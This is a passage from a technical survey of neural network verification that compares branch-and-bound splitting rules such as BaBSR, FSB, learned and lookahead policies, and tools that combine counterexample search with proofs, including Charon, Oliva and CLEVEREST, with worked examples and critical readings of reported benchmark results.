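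A later version, VeriX+, ranks the pixels using computed bounds on the output. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) reports that the new ranking makes explanations smaller. It also adds a binary search, which keeps the pixel order and saves time without making explanations smaller, and QuickXplain, which gives smaller explanations than the binary search but takes longer. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) presents a faster method than VeriX+ but finds that VeriX+ gives smaller explanations on handwritten digits.

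### BaBSR: estimating the gain from the relaxation

For splits on neurons, the standard cheap rule is BaBSR, which Bunel and colleagues designed for image networks. It scores every neuron with a single backward pass through the network. Let l and u be the ends of the range of a neuron's input, and let b be the neuron's bias. Let λ be minus the weight with which the neuron's output enters the lower bound on y, so a positive λ means that the neuron pushes y down. The score is

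s = | max(0, λ·b) − λ·b·u/(u − l) + max(0, λ)·u·l/(u − l) |

The last two terms are what the relaxed neuron currently contributes to the constant part of the bound. The first term stands for its contribution after the split, with the sign reversed, which is 0 if the neuron is inactive and λ·b if it is active. If even the highest score is below a threshold, BaBSR ranks the neurons by a backup score:

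t = −max(0, λ)·u·l/(u − l)

This is λ times the gap between the ReLU and the upper line of its relaxation at zero.

The estimate is rough. Suppose y = 1 − ReLU(x + 0.2), with x between −1.2 and 0.8. The neuron's input runs from −1 to 1, b is 0.2 and λ is 1, so BaBSR's estimate of the gain is s = |0.2 − 0.1 − 0.5| = 0.4. Before the split, the relaxation gives y ≥ 0.4 − 0.5·x, so the lower bound on y is 0. The split actually raises this bound by 1 on the inactive half, where y is exactly 1, and by 0 on the active half, where y = 0.8 − x can still be 0.

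The estimate is off because BaBSR drops the terms that contain x. Shi and colleagues explain that BaBSR stops carrying the bound backwards just before the split neuron and ignores the leftover coefficients. Their rule stores linear bounds on every neuron in terms of the network's inputs, from the first verification attempt. It uses these bounds to carry the leftover terms to the input in one step, which recovers the gains of 1 and 0 in the example.

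The difference matters most for strongly curved activation functions. On 100 queries about a small network with sine activations, replacing a generalised BaBSR with this rule raised the number verified from 9 to 56. On the largest network with GeLU activations, a smooth relative of ReLU, the number fell from 39 to 36. On four vision transformers where the verifier split only ReLU neurons, it verified the same number of queries with this rule as with Filtered Smart Branching, the method described next.

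BaBSR gives both neurons of the original small network a score of 0. Its scores are based on a relaxation whose lower line has slope u/(u − l), here 0.5, and with that slope the bound is already exact. The scores would not help a verifier that used the crude slope of 0 choose between the two neurons, although splitting one proves the property and splitting the other does not.

### Filtered Smart Branching: testing a shortlist

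Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) uses scores like BaBSR's to draw up a shortlist and then tests the shortlist with real bounds. In each layer it takes the neuron with the highest main score and the neuron with the highest backup score. It computes lower bounds on both halves for each of these candidates with two fast methods, one of which is CROWN, and keeps the tighter result. It then picks the candidate d that maximises

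min( bound on first half of d, bound on second half of d )

A network with three layers of ReLU neurons has at most six candidates, so each decision needs at most twelve pairs of fast bounds instead of thousands. FSB ranks candidates by the worse half of each split because both halves must be proved.

De Palma and colleagues also replaced the maximum in BaBSR's formula for the main score with a minimum, which they say favours splits that help both halves. The new formula does not seem to do that for a neuron like the one in the example. Splitting that neuron raises the constant part of the bound by 0.4 on the active half and 0.6 on the inactive half. BaBSR's maximum returns the smaller gain, 0.4, while the new minimum returns 0.6.

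Whatever the explanation, the change reduced the average number of subproblems on all three networks tested, even without the shortlist test. But on the deepest network, the verifier's average time per query rose from 234 to 256 seconds. With the new score, the verifier split neurons in early layers more often, and each such split required it to recompute the ranges of all the later layers.

### Learning to imitate strong branching

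In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar (2019) trained a neural network to predict which split strong branching would choose. They used a graph network, which takes a graph as input, and represented the network being verified as that graph. Each neuron is a node with features such as its range and bias, and each weight is an edge. The model passes information forwards and backwards through the layers several times, then scores every candidate split.

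The training target measures how far a split closes the gap to a proof. If the lower bound is L before the split and L₁ and L₂ on the two halves, the improvement is

m = ( min(L₁, 0) + min(L₂, 0) − 2·L ) / ( −2·L )

The measure m is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the split proves both halves. On the small network, where L is −0.25, splitting on x₁ gives m = 1 and splitting on x₂ gives m = 0.2. Lu and Kumar sorted the candidates into a few classes by m and penalised the model when a candidate from a lower class outscored one from a higher class or came too close to its score. They did not train the model to rank candidates of similar quality.

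Lu and Kumar took shortcuts even in producing the training data. They built queries from 565 images and ran strong branching only on candidates that BaBSR rated highly and a random sample from every layer. They ran a full search with strong branching on a quarter of the queries that did not time out. For the rest, they took up to ten steps with a rule that takes little compute, applied strong branching once, and repeated this to collect about 20 examples per query.

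The trained model roughly halved both the number of branches and the time. On the easiest queries, average branches fell from 579 with BaBSR to 286, and average time from 545 to 273 seconds. On the hardest, the time fell from 3,128 to 1,577 seconds, and the share of queries that timed out fell from 41% to 22%. Updating the model during each search reduced that share to 18%. But Lu and Kumar chose the size of the allowed perturbations by running BaBSR, so their hard queries are ones on which BaBSR in particular was slow. This probably makes any other method look somewhat better by comparison.

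As a safeguard, the verifier also computes m after each split, and if m is below a threshold, a fast hand-written rule makes the decision instead. Without this, one bad choice tends to lead to more, because the two new subproblems look much like the old one to the model, so it is likely to make a similar choice on both.

Two years later, FSB, which needs no training, did better than the graph network. De Palma and colleagues retrained the network for their own bounding method, omitted its updates during the search, and compared the rules on queries from the same benchmark, with a limit of one hour per query.

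| Network | Rule | Average time (s) | Average subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | BaBSR | 823 | 146,700 | 20% |
| Base | Graph network | 634 | 92,904 | 14% |
| Base | FSB | 546 | 85,434 | 12% |
| Wide | BaBSR | 524 | 67,496 | 11% |
| Wide | Graph network | 275 | 25,337 | 6% |
| Wide | FSB | 247 | 20,324 | 6% |
| Deep | BaBSR | 234 | 15,443 | 4% |
| Deep | Graph network | 88 | 3,959 | 1% |
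| Deep | FSB | 32 | 1,702 | 0% |

The graph network beat BaBSR by a wide margin, so it had learned something useful. But computing a dozen real bounds per decision worked better than predicting them with the network.

### Learning from the size of the search tree

Strong branching evaluates choices only one split ahead. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can in principle learn which choices lead to small trees many splits later. Swisa and Katz (2025) built such a policy for Marabou in *Learning to Split*. At each step it picks an unstable neuron to split and which half to explore first, based on the neurons' ranges, the depth of the search and the scores from existing rules.

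The training penalises large subtrees. If k neurons are still unstable when the policy makes a split, the full tree below that point would contain 2ᵏ − 1 splits. Once the verifier has finished with the subtree, the policy receives

reward = −(splits actually made) / (2ᵏ − 1)

With five unstable neurons and three splits made, the reward is −3/31, or about −0.1. Swisa and Katz chose this formula because a fixed penalty per step did not guide the search well enough. But the denominator grows so fast that the reward is almost zero when many neurons are unstable. With k = 40, a subtree of 100,000 splits gives a reward of only about −0.0000001. The policy can therefore learn very little from the reward about choices near the top of the tree, which matter most.

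That may be partly why the policy needed examples to learn from. Training from scratch gave no overall gain, so Swisa and Katz first had the policy imitate Marabou's existing rules for 5,000 steps and then let it explore for 40,000 more. They trained two policies this way, one for safety properties of the ACAS Xu networks and one for robustness queries about a single ACAS Xu network. Each took about two hours to train, using about 5% of the queries in its benchmark.

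On the remaining safety queries, the learned policy solved 147 of 170 in an average of 693 seconds, counting each timeout as an hour. BaBSR solved 145 and averaged 776 seconds. Polarity, a rule that favours neurons whose range is balanced around zero, solved 143 and averaged 771. On 2,970 robustness queries, the policy solved 2,848 and Polarity 2,826, and the policy's average time was 6% lower. The time savings of up to 56% that Swisa and Katz report are relative to Pseudo-Impact, the weakest of the three built-in rules on these queries. Pseudo-Impact also made the first three splits in every run, so the methods differed only in their choices further down the tree.

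### Splitting where the relaxation went wrong

A failed bound contains information that BaBSR does not use. When a verifier computes a lower bound as a linear function of the inputs, it can find the point where that function is lowest by setting each input to the bottom of its range if its coefficient is positive or zero, and to the top if it is negative. On the small network this point is the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, which is a spurious counterexample because it violates the property only in the relaxation.

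Li, Song and Li (2026) use this point to choose the split in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*. For each unstable neuron they take its input z* at the spurious counterexample and measure how far the upper line of the relaxation lies above the true ReLU there. They call this the directional relaxation gap. If A is the coefficient of the neuron's output in the lower bound on y, the score is

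|A| · ( u·(z* − l)/(u − l) − ReLU(z*) ) if A is negative, and 0 otherwise

The score leaves out neurons with a positive coefficient because they depend on the lower line, whose slope α the verifier can tune without a split. The upper line is fixed by l and u, so only a split can tighten it. On the small network, both coefficients are positive, so both scores are 0. This is reasonable because tuning the slopes already proves the property.

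To motivate the rule, Li and colleagues compare a neuron whose input ranges from −2 to 18 with one whose input ranges from −4 to 4. At a spurious counterexample where the inputs are 8 and 0, the gaps are 1 and 2, so the narrower neuron is the better one to split. This is a good argument against ranking neurons by width, but a weaker one against BaBSR, which with equal weights and no bias would score the two neurons 1.8 and 2 and make the same choice. The two rules make different choices at a spurious counterexample where the inputs are 0 and 3. The gaps there are 1.8 and 0.5, so the new rule picks the wider neuron, while BaBSR still picks the narrower one.

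The results depend heavily on the network. On a deep image classifier, the new rule needed 8 branches on average, against 1,699 for BaBSR and 6 for FSB. It was also the fastest of the three, at 7.1 seconds against 9.8 and 10.3. On a wide classifier, a few very bad cases raised its average to 52,884 branches, against 33,533 for BaBSR, even though it needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the queries. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks tested.

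Li and colleagues also tried replacing the coefficient A with the ordinary gradient of the network at the spurious counterexample. On the deep classifier, the average number of branches rose from 8 to 310,939. A neuron that is inactive at the counterexample has a gradient of zero there, so the rule passes over it even if it is active elsewhere in the region and causes most of the slack. ReluVal avoids this problem because it bounds the gradient over the whole box.

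### Lookahead branching

FSB tries each shortlisted split and checks the bounds immediately afterwards. Davis and colleagues extend this to further splits with lookahead branching. The verifier makes a candidate split, uses a fast rule to choose another split in each half, and scores the four resulting subproblems. FSB is the special case with one level of trial splits. The trial splits can also yield phase-fixing lemmas, the proved facts about neurons described in the previous section.

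In Marabou, the score counts how many further neurons stop being unstable. If a split settles a neurons in one half and b in the other, the score is

a·b / (a + b + 1)

Settling 9 neurons in one half and 1 in the other scores about 0.8, whereas settling 5 in each scores about 2.3. With two levels, the verifier applies the formula to the last splits first and then combines the results in the same way. In α,β-CROWN, the score uses the neurons' ranges and their estimated influence on the output:

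S₀ + 0.5 · S₁·S₂ / (S₁ + S₂ + 1)

Here S₀ is the score of the first split, and S₁ and S₂ are the scores of the splits that follow in its two halves.

Davis and colleagues limit the computation by testing only 10 candidates in Marabou and 15 in α,β-CROWN, and by using lookahead only for the first five levels or rounds of splitting. The verifier then returns to its usual rule. In Marabou, they intend to shortlist the neurons whose sign is most uncertain, but the printed formula, the larger of u/l and l/u, favors the most lopsided neurons. Both ratios are negative, and the larger one is closest to zero for those neurons. This may only be a misprint.

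The experiments ran Marabou on 2,355 queries with a limit of 30 minutes each. NAP is a benchmark of properties defined by patterns of active neurons, NN4Sys contains networks used in computer systems, and the four MNIST sets contain queries about networks that recognize handwritten digits. Times are averages in seconds over the queries that each version solved.

| Benchmark (queries) | Base rule | Solved, rule alone | Solved, with lookahead | Time, rule alone | Time, with lookahead |
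|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP (235) | BaBSR | 30 | 47 | 29.0 | 3.7 |
| NAP (235) | Pseudo-Impact | 19 | 24 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| NN4Sys (120) | BaBSR | 80 | 80 | 127.1 | 114.9 |
| NN4Sys (120) | Pseudo-Impact | 82 | 94 | 149.9 | 238.1 |
| MNIST 20x20 (500) | BaBSR | 183 | 192 | 100.5 | 130.6 |
| MNIST 20x20 (500) | Pseudo-Impact | 130 | 141 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| MNIST 2x256 (500) | BaBSR | 370 | 369 | 28.3 | 30.3 |
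| MNIST 2x256 (500) | Pseudo-Impact | 405 | 407 | 77.9 | 83.1 |
| MNIST 4x256 (500) | BaBSR | 281 | 286 | 30.1 | 30.5 |
| MNIST 4x256 (500) | Pseudo-Impact | 298 | 295 | 72.5 | 52.2 |
| MNIST 6x256 (500) | BaBSR | 248 | 254 | 86.1 | 94.0 |
| MNIST 6x256 (500) | Pseudo-Impact | 240 | 240 | 42.5 | 40.9 |

The "up to 57%" more solved queries in the paper's abstract comes from the rise from 30 to 47 on NAP. Over all six benchmarks the gain is much smaller, from 1,192 to 1,228 with BaBSR and from 1,174 to 1,201 with Pseudo-Impact. Two of the twelve comparisons show a small loss. The average times are hard to compare because solving more hard queries adds their long running times to a method's average.

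The NAP result also looks sensitive to the settings. Davis and colleagues varied what they call lookahead depth, which seems to be the number of levels on which the verifier uses lookahead. The tool solved 47 queries with a value of 5, 45 with 10, and 36 with each of 1, 4, 6 and 8. Every setting beat plain BaBSR, which solved 30, but there is no obvious reason why 5 should be so much better than 4 or 6. On NN4Sys, the better choice of splits didn't save time by itself. Without the lemmas, lookahead with BaBSR took 148 seconds, compared with 127 for BaBSR alone.

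Lookahead can slow down easy queries but save time on hard ones. On one easy NAP query, it increased the total time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, including 2.17 seconds for trial splits. On one hard NN4Sys query, the trial splits took 7 seconds, but the total time fell from 538 to 66 seconds.

In α,β-CROWN, lookahead mainly improves speed over FSB. Across six benchmarks, it raised the number of solved queries from 617 to 619. On queries that needed branch and bound and ended in a proof, the average speedup ranged from 15% to 24%. The number solved was the same whether lookahead was used for 1, 5 or 10 rounds. FSB already tests real bounds, so it probably leaves less room for improvement than BaBSR does in Marabou.

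### What each rule costs

The rules differ in how much they compute for each decision and in what they need beforehand.

| Rule | Work per decision | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Smear | Gradient bounds over the current box | Few enough inputs for input splitting to work |
| Strong branching | Two bounds for every candidate | Nothing |
| BaBSR | One backward pass | Ranges of the neurons |
| FSB | One backward pass, then fast bounds on both halves of up to two candidates per layer | Ranges of the neurons |
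| Graph network | Several passes of the learned model | Training examples from strong branching, using the same bounding method |
| Reinforcement learning | One evaluation of the learned model | About two hours of training on related queries, plus existing rules to imitate |
| Directional relaxation gap | Very little, since it reuses coefficients from the last bound | A verifier that computes linear bounds |
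| Lookahead | Six rounds of bound propagation per candidate, near the top of the tree only | A base rule, and settings for depth and number of candidates |

The longer each bound takes to compute, the more time a heuristic can reasonably spend choosing a split. De Palma and colleagues ran 100 iterations of a numerical solver for each bound, so the time FSB spent on its shortlist was negligible by comparison. FSB's overhead becomes noticeable when bounds take less time or the trees are small. On Li and colleagues' deep classifier, FSB needed slightly fewer branches than the directional relaxation gap but took 45% longer.

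Most of the added time for a learned policy goes into training it before the first query, so whether it saves time overall depends on how many related queries follow. Compared with Polarity, Swisa and Katz's policy saved about 79 seconds per safety query and 21 seconds per robustness query. At those rates, it takes roughly 90 safety queries or 350 robustness queries to make up for two hours of training.

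## Searching for counterexamples and proofs together

A good splitting rule shortens a proof, but it helps little when the property is false, because only a counterexample can end the search early. No one knows in advance whether the property holds, so many tools search for a proof and a counterexample together. Some use the results of each search in the other.

### Why nobody has to trust a falsifier

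The verifier checks each input a falsifier returns by running the network on it and confirming that every coordinate lies in its allowed range. If a bug in the PGD code lets a step leave the allowed set, the range check rejects the result. If the gradients are wrong, at worst the search returns an input that is not a counterexample. The falsifier can therefore be a random number generator, a learned model or a program with bugs.

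A falsifier's failure to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a deliberately badly written loss function. It reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the dataset caused a numerical error. But from several random initialisations, their tool soon found inputs on which the computation returned "not a number". Researchers have also built networks whose counterexamples standard attacks miss, and a later section covers these.

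A failed attack still yields the worst input it found and the value of y at that input. A verifier can use both to decide what to do next.

### Charon

*Optimization + Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) presents Charon, a tool built around this idea. Charon works on robustness queries, where y is the correct label's score minus the highest other score. It handles a box of inputs as follows.

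1. Run PGD to make y as small as possible, and call the best point x*. If y ≤ 0 there, return x* as a counterexample.
2. Let a learned policy choose a relaxation. The options are intervals, which treat each neuron's range separately, and zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes that keep track of some dependencies between neurons. The policy also chooses how many such shapes the relaxation may use at once.
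3. If the relaxation proves y > 0 on the box, return "verified".
4. Otherwise, let the policy cut the box in two, and start again on each part.

The policy uses four numbers: the distance from the centre of the box to x*, the value of y at x*, the size of the gradient there, and the average width of the box. It cuts the box along either its widest dimension or its most influential one, at a point between its centre and x*. Anderson and colleagues tuned the policy to minimise total running time on 12 queries about ACAS Xu, the aircraft networks with five inputs. A query that timed out after 700 seconds counted as 1,400 seconds.

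Their example is a small network that computes "exclusive or". With h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the scores of its two labels are

score₁ = h₁ − 2·h₂ and score₀ = 1 − h₁ + 2·h₂

The property is that label 1 wins whenever both inputs are between 0.3 and 0.7. PGD finds no counterexample, since there is none, and zonotopes fail to prove the property on the whole square. Charon cuts the square at x₁ = 0.5. Zonotopes prove the left half but not the right, so Charon cuts the right half at x₂ = 0.42. Intervals are enough to prove the lower piece, where h₁ is at least 0.8 and h₂ at most 0.12, so score₁ is at least 0.56 and score₀ at most 0.44. Zonotopes prove the remaining piece.

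#### Soundness and delta-completeness

Charon is sound for the same reason as any branch-and-bound verifier. The two parts of each cut together cover the box, and Anderson and colleagues assume that the relaxation is sound. The policy and PGD do not affect soundness.

However, the search might never end. If the property is false and PGD keeps missing the counterexample, the boxes around it shrink forever. Anderson and colleagues therefore change the test in the first step from y ≤ 0 to y ≤ δ, for some small positive δ. They prove that the search then always stops and returns either "verified" or a δ-counterexample, an allowed input where y is at most δ. This guarantee is called delta-completeness.

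The small network from the earlier sections, y = 0.3 + ReLU(x₁) − 0.5·x₁ + 0.1·ReLU(x₂) − 0.05·x₂, shows why this works. On a box with sides of length w, the crude relaxation gives a lower bound at most 1.1·w below the true minimum, and y varies by at most 0.55·w. So if y > δ at the point that PGD returns, the lower bound on the whole box is greater than δ − 1.65·w. Once w is below δ/1.65, every box is settled, because either the tested point has y ≤ δ or the bound is positive. The argument holds for any tested point, so it would still hold if the attack always returned the centre of the box.

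The theorem assumes that the relaxation tightens in proportion to the size of the box and that each cut shrinks the diameter of both parts by at least a fixed factor. Anderson and colleagues write that the second assumption is easy to ensure by keeping the cut away from the boundary. That condition seems too weak, because a policy that always halved the same dimension would also satisfy it.

A δ-counterexample is also weaker than a counterexample. With δ = 0.5, Charon could report the origin as a δ-counterexample for the small network, even though y is 0.3 there and the property holds. Running the network on the reported input shows whether it violates the property. If it doesn't, a tool should return "unknown" to keep its "falsified" verdicts correct. Such cases should be rare when δ is close to zero.

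#### What the experiments measured

The benchmark had 602 queries about seven image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. In each query, the pixels above a certain brightness could become brighter. Charon solved 59.7% more queries than the more precise of two versions of AI2, an earlier tool that relies on relaxation alone, and 84.7% more than the less precise one. On the 585 queries about fully connected networks, it solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

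The attack accounts for some of this. Charon falsified 123 of the 585 queries, Reluplex falsified one, and ReluVal falsified none. AI2 cannot falsify queries.

The evidence for the learned policy is less direct. On queries where the property holds, ReluVal, which uses a hand-written splitting rule, solved only 35% to 70% of what Charon solved. But the two tools also use different relaxations, and Anderson and colleagues did not run Charon with a hand-written policy. Still, the learned policy worked on images even though it was tuned on only 12 queries with five inputs.

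### From a failed proof to the next attack

The input at which a failed bound is lowest is often a spurious counterexample, but it can be a real one that an attack would have missed. Take the earlier example y = 0.4 − ReLU(1000·x − 999), with x between −1 and 1, whose gradient is zero outside a narrow region that random samples easily miss. The upper line of the triangle relaxation gives

y ≥ 0.4 − 0.5·(x + 1)

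The right-hand side is lowest at x = 1, and there the real network outputs −0.6. One run of the network falsifies the property.

Even if the point is spurious, it can still be a good place to start an attack. For example, adding 2·ReLU(1000·x − 999.5) to the output raises y at x = 1 to 0.4. The relaxation may replace the new neuron with 0, so the relaxation's lowest point is still x = 1. The network's gradient there is not zero, so PGD with steps of 0.0001 moves left from x = 1 until it reaches the counterexamples between 0.9994 and 0.9996, which occupy 0.01% of the range.

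#### Ordering the labels

Failed bounds can also tell a verifier which open subproblem to attack first. Guo, Wan and colleagues, in *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, split a robustness query by label, with one subproblem for each wrong answer the classifier could give. The network is robust exactly when it can give none of them. They compute a range for every label's score over all allowed inputs, and define the affinity of a wrong label s to the correct label r as

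A(s, r) = uₛ − lᵣ if uₛ ≥ lᵣ, and −∞ otherwise

where uₛ is the top of the range for s and lᵣ the bottom of the range for r. The tool solves the subproblems in descending order of affinity and stops at the first counterexample. Since lᵣ is the same for every wrong label, this amounts to sorting the labels by how high their scores might go.

In one example, the correct label's score lies between 1 and 14. The other labels have ranges of 4 to 24, −4 to 8 and −11 to 0, so their affinities are 23, 7 and −∞. The tool drops the last label without solving its subproblem because its score can never reach the correct label's. The order in which the tool tries the labels is a heuristic and may be wrong, but dropping a label is a proof step that depends on valid ranges.

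This second use accounts for the largest speedups. Guo and colleagues added their method to four verifiers and report speedups of up to 218 times. The largest was on a convolutional network, where the time for 100 images fell from 2,362 seconds to about 11, including 10.5 for the sorting. The network was robust on all 100 images, so there were no counterexamples to find, and the speedup came entirely from dropping labels. Neurify, one of the four verifiers, already dropped impossible labels, so its speedup of at most 4.55 times is a better measure of what the order contributes. The speedup on DeepZ, another of the four, disappeared with large perturbations, where the ranges overlap and almost every label stays on the list.

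#### Ordering the open leaves

Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, rank the leaves of the search tree itself. Their tool, Oliva, gives each open leaf a suspiciousness score:

λ·d/K + (1 − λ)·L/L_min

Here d is the number of splits above the leaf, K the number of neurons in the network, L the (negative) lower bound on the leaf and L_min the lowest such bound. The score includes depth because each split tightens the bound, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is more likely to reflect a real violation. In practice depth has little effect. With the paper's setting of λ = 0.5 and a network of 3,172 neurons, thirty more splits raise the score by less than 0.005, so the order is close to "lowest bound first".

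The greedy version always works on the most suspicious leaf. A second version is based on simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts some bad moves early on. It sometimes picks a branch at random as it descends the tree, but does so less often as the search goes on. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses a similar estimate with Monte Carlo tree search, which records a reward for each node and favours branches that have looked promising. All three methods must still close every leaf before they return "verified".

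Zhang and colleagues compared Oliva with three other verifiers on 690 queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The baseline uses the same bounds and splitting rule as Oliva but takes the leaves in the order they arise. The table shows how many queries each verifier solved.

| Network (queries) | Baseline | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
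| MNIST, 2 layers (100) | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 layers (78) | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10, base (173) | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10, deep (143) | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10, wide (196) | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |

Oliva's gains came from queries whose property is false. When the property is true, Oliva took about as long as the baseline, as expected from a method that changes the order of the search. The speedup over the baseline reached 80 times, but the median was 2.2, and on one query the greedy version took about 50 times as long.

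The comparison with the other tools is hard to interpret for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues describe a machine with eight processor cores and don't mention a graphics processor, which α,β-CROWN relies on for speed. They also mention an initial attack only for NeuralSAT, and it is a random one. Running PGD first might have settled many of the falsified queries before the order of the leaves mattered.

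### From the attack to the proof

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), an older scheme from software and hardware verification, replaces the system with a simpler one that allows every behaviour of the original and some others. If the property holds for the simpler system, it holds for the original. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the tool checks whether it also occurs in the original. A counterexample that doesn't is called spurious. The tool uses it to find where the simplification was too coarse, undoes part of the simplification, and tries again.

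For neural networks the simplification can consist of merging neurons. Let

y = 0.5 − 0.3·ReLU(x) − 0.3·ReLU(0.5·x)

with x between −1 and 1. ReLU(x) is never smaller than ReLU(0.5·x), so a network with the single term 0.6·ReLU(x) gives a valid lower bound on y. Its minimum is −0.1, at x = 1. The original outputs 0.05 there, so the counterexample is spurious and the tool has to separate the two neurons again.

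A standard CEGAR tool calls a full verifier in every round. In *CLEVEREST*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues observed that the early, coarse networks have many counterexamples, which a quick attack can find as well as a verifier can. Their tool runs PGD on the merged network, refines the network if the attack succeeds, and calls the verifier only if it fails. The tool also uses PGD to build the initial merged network, merging neurons until the attack finds a violation and then undoing the last merge. A weak attack only increases the number of verifier calls, and every "verified" verdict still requires at least one.

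The tool solved 62 of 90 queries about ACAS Xu with a three-hour limit for each, while CEGAR-NN, which it extends, solved 41. All the queries had true properties. On queries that both solved, the average time fell from 3,584 to 2,076 seconds, and the average number of verifier calls fell from 2.24 to exactly one.

The difference in solved queries has another cause besides speed. On 28 queries, the verifier inside CEGAR-NN wrongly reported that a merged network had no counterexample. Having both very small and very large weights in the same network triggers this error. The original properties were all true, so the final verdicts would have been right, but without a valid proof. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted these queries as unsolved. In their own tool, PGD found the counterexamples first, so the error did not occur.

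Adding the attack to the refinement loop gave an average speedup of 29.5 times on 900 robustness queries, almost all with false properties. This speedup is weaker evidence for the method, because an ordinary attack on the original network would probably have settled most of those queries.

An attack can also reduce the set of inputs that a proof has to cover. In *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues look for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. If PGD finds a counterexample at distance ε̂, the nearest one is at most that far away, so their tool computes the neurons' ranges only for inputs within ε̂ of the image. Narrower ranges leave fewer unstable neurons, each of which would add a yes-or-no variable to the optimisation problem an exact solver must then solve. The paper reports speedups of up to 69 times.

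The verifier can safely use a counterexample found by PGD because it can check the counterexample by running the network. But if PGD finds none, there is no ε̂, and the printed algorithm has no step for that case. A tool that guessed a value for ε̂ could miss real counterexamples.

By default, the solver searches only for inputs that receive the runner-up label, the one with the second-highest score on the original image. If it finds none, the tool reports "robust", although it has not ruled out misclassification as any other label. Guo and colleagues found that the runner-up is not always the label that a perturbation reaches most easily.

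### Fuzzing, with and without a proof

Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs and watching for failures. In the most common kind, coverage-guided fuzzing, the fuzzer keeps an input to alter further if it made the program do something new, such as take a branch that no earlier input had taken.

Branch coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, which executes nearly the same lines of code for every input. TensorFuzz instead counts an input as new if the activations of chosen neurons are further than a set distance from those of every input it has kept. Odena and Goodfellow chose this measure partly because a simpler one, the share of neurons that have ever been active, is too easy to satisfy. About 25 random test images activate nearly every neuron of a digit classifier.

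*Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) presents a fuzzer that processes all the queries about one network in parallel. In each round, it applies gradient steps, random noise or a push towards the edge of the allowed set, with step sizes scaled to the width of each input's range. It tests up to 40 times as many inputs per second as a sequential version. On a traffic sign benchmark, it found about 75,000 violations in one minute, while the sequential version found about 19,000 even with a minute for each query. Both activated 100% of the neurons, so neuron coverage did not indicate how many violations remained.

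The violation counts also need careful interpretation, because one violation is enough to falsify a property. The traffic-sign benchmark has at most 45 queries, so its 75,000 violations average more than 1,600 per query. On the largest benchmark, the batch version found only about 1.5 times as many violations as the sequential one. Zhang and Sui state that their method cannot certify safety.

Proof-guided fuzzing chooses inputs based on what a proof attempt has left unproven. People use the term loosely, as they do related terms. For example, *SoK* (2026), a survey of hardware fuzzing, defines all fuzzing as "guided verification". In the narrower sense, the fuzzer draws inputs only from leaves that the verifier has not closed. Charon fits this sense because it repeats its attack only on boxes that it has failed to verify.

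If a property fails on one millionth of the allowed inputs, as in the earlier case, and a verifier has closed leaves that make up 99% of the set, all the counterexamples lie in the remaining 1%. Sampling only there makes each sample a hundred times as likely to hit one, and lowers the chance that a thousand samples miss them all from 99.9% to about 90%. Gradients improve the odds further. Sampling is simplest when the leaves are boxes. A leaf that fixes the signs of neurons has an irregular shape, so the fuzzer has to discard or repair samples that fall outside it.

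#### Examples from ordinary software

Many program verifiers prove a property by searching for a counterexample and failing to find one. When they do find one, the programmer often sees only a message such as "postcondition violated". *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026) describes Proof2Test, a tool that turns the counterexample behind such a message into a test the programmer can run. A related technique deliberately inserts false properties so that the failed proofs produce tests that reach chosen parts of the code.

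A proof can also help a fuzzer recognise a failure. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker for proofs that accompany small programs loaded into an operating system's kernel. The developers proved Keel sound, then ran it alongside an older, unproved checker on about 64 million altered proofs. When the older checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, either the older checker had a bug or the step was valid but outside Keel's specification, so the developers read each case by hand. Fuzzing exposed five bugs in the older checker, two of which no other method had found.

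Keel itself never crashed, hung or leaked memory. Its developers note that this doesn't strengthen the proof, but it does test the proof's assumptions, such as that the compiler is correct.

The best kind of guidance depends on the program. In *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026), plain coverage-guided fuzzing found no bugs in the program verifier VerCors, but fuzzing with inputs generated from the grammar of its input language found some. In another verifier, VeriFast, coverage-guided fuzzing without a grammar found three bugs, two of them new.

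### What an unfinished run still proves

If a tool runs out of time, it returns "unknown" for the query, but it may already have proved part of the property. How much it has proved depends on how it divides the work.

| Tool | What holds after an early stop | Where the property is proved |
|---|---|---|
| Charon | Every box that the relaxation proved stays proved | On those boxes |
| Eager falsification | No allowed input receives a label that the tool has ruled out | On the whole set, for those labels only |
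| Oliva | Every closed leaf stays proved | On inputs whose neuron signs match a closed leaf |
| CLEVEREST | The current merged network still allows every behaviour of the original | Nowhere, until the verifier accepts a merged network |
| Zhu and colleagues' tool | The nearest counterexample is no further away than the one PGD found | Nowhere, from the attack alone |
| TensorFuzz and the batch fuzzer | Every violation found so far is real | Nowhere |

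In the "exclusive or" example, if Charon had stopped before the last piece, it would have proved the property on 65% of the square. A simple range check would then show whether a later input is covered by the proof. For an Oliva leaf, the check is to run the network and compare the signs of the split neurons. Neither partial result protects against an attacker, who can choose an input from the unproved part.

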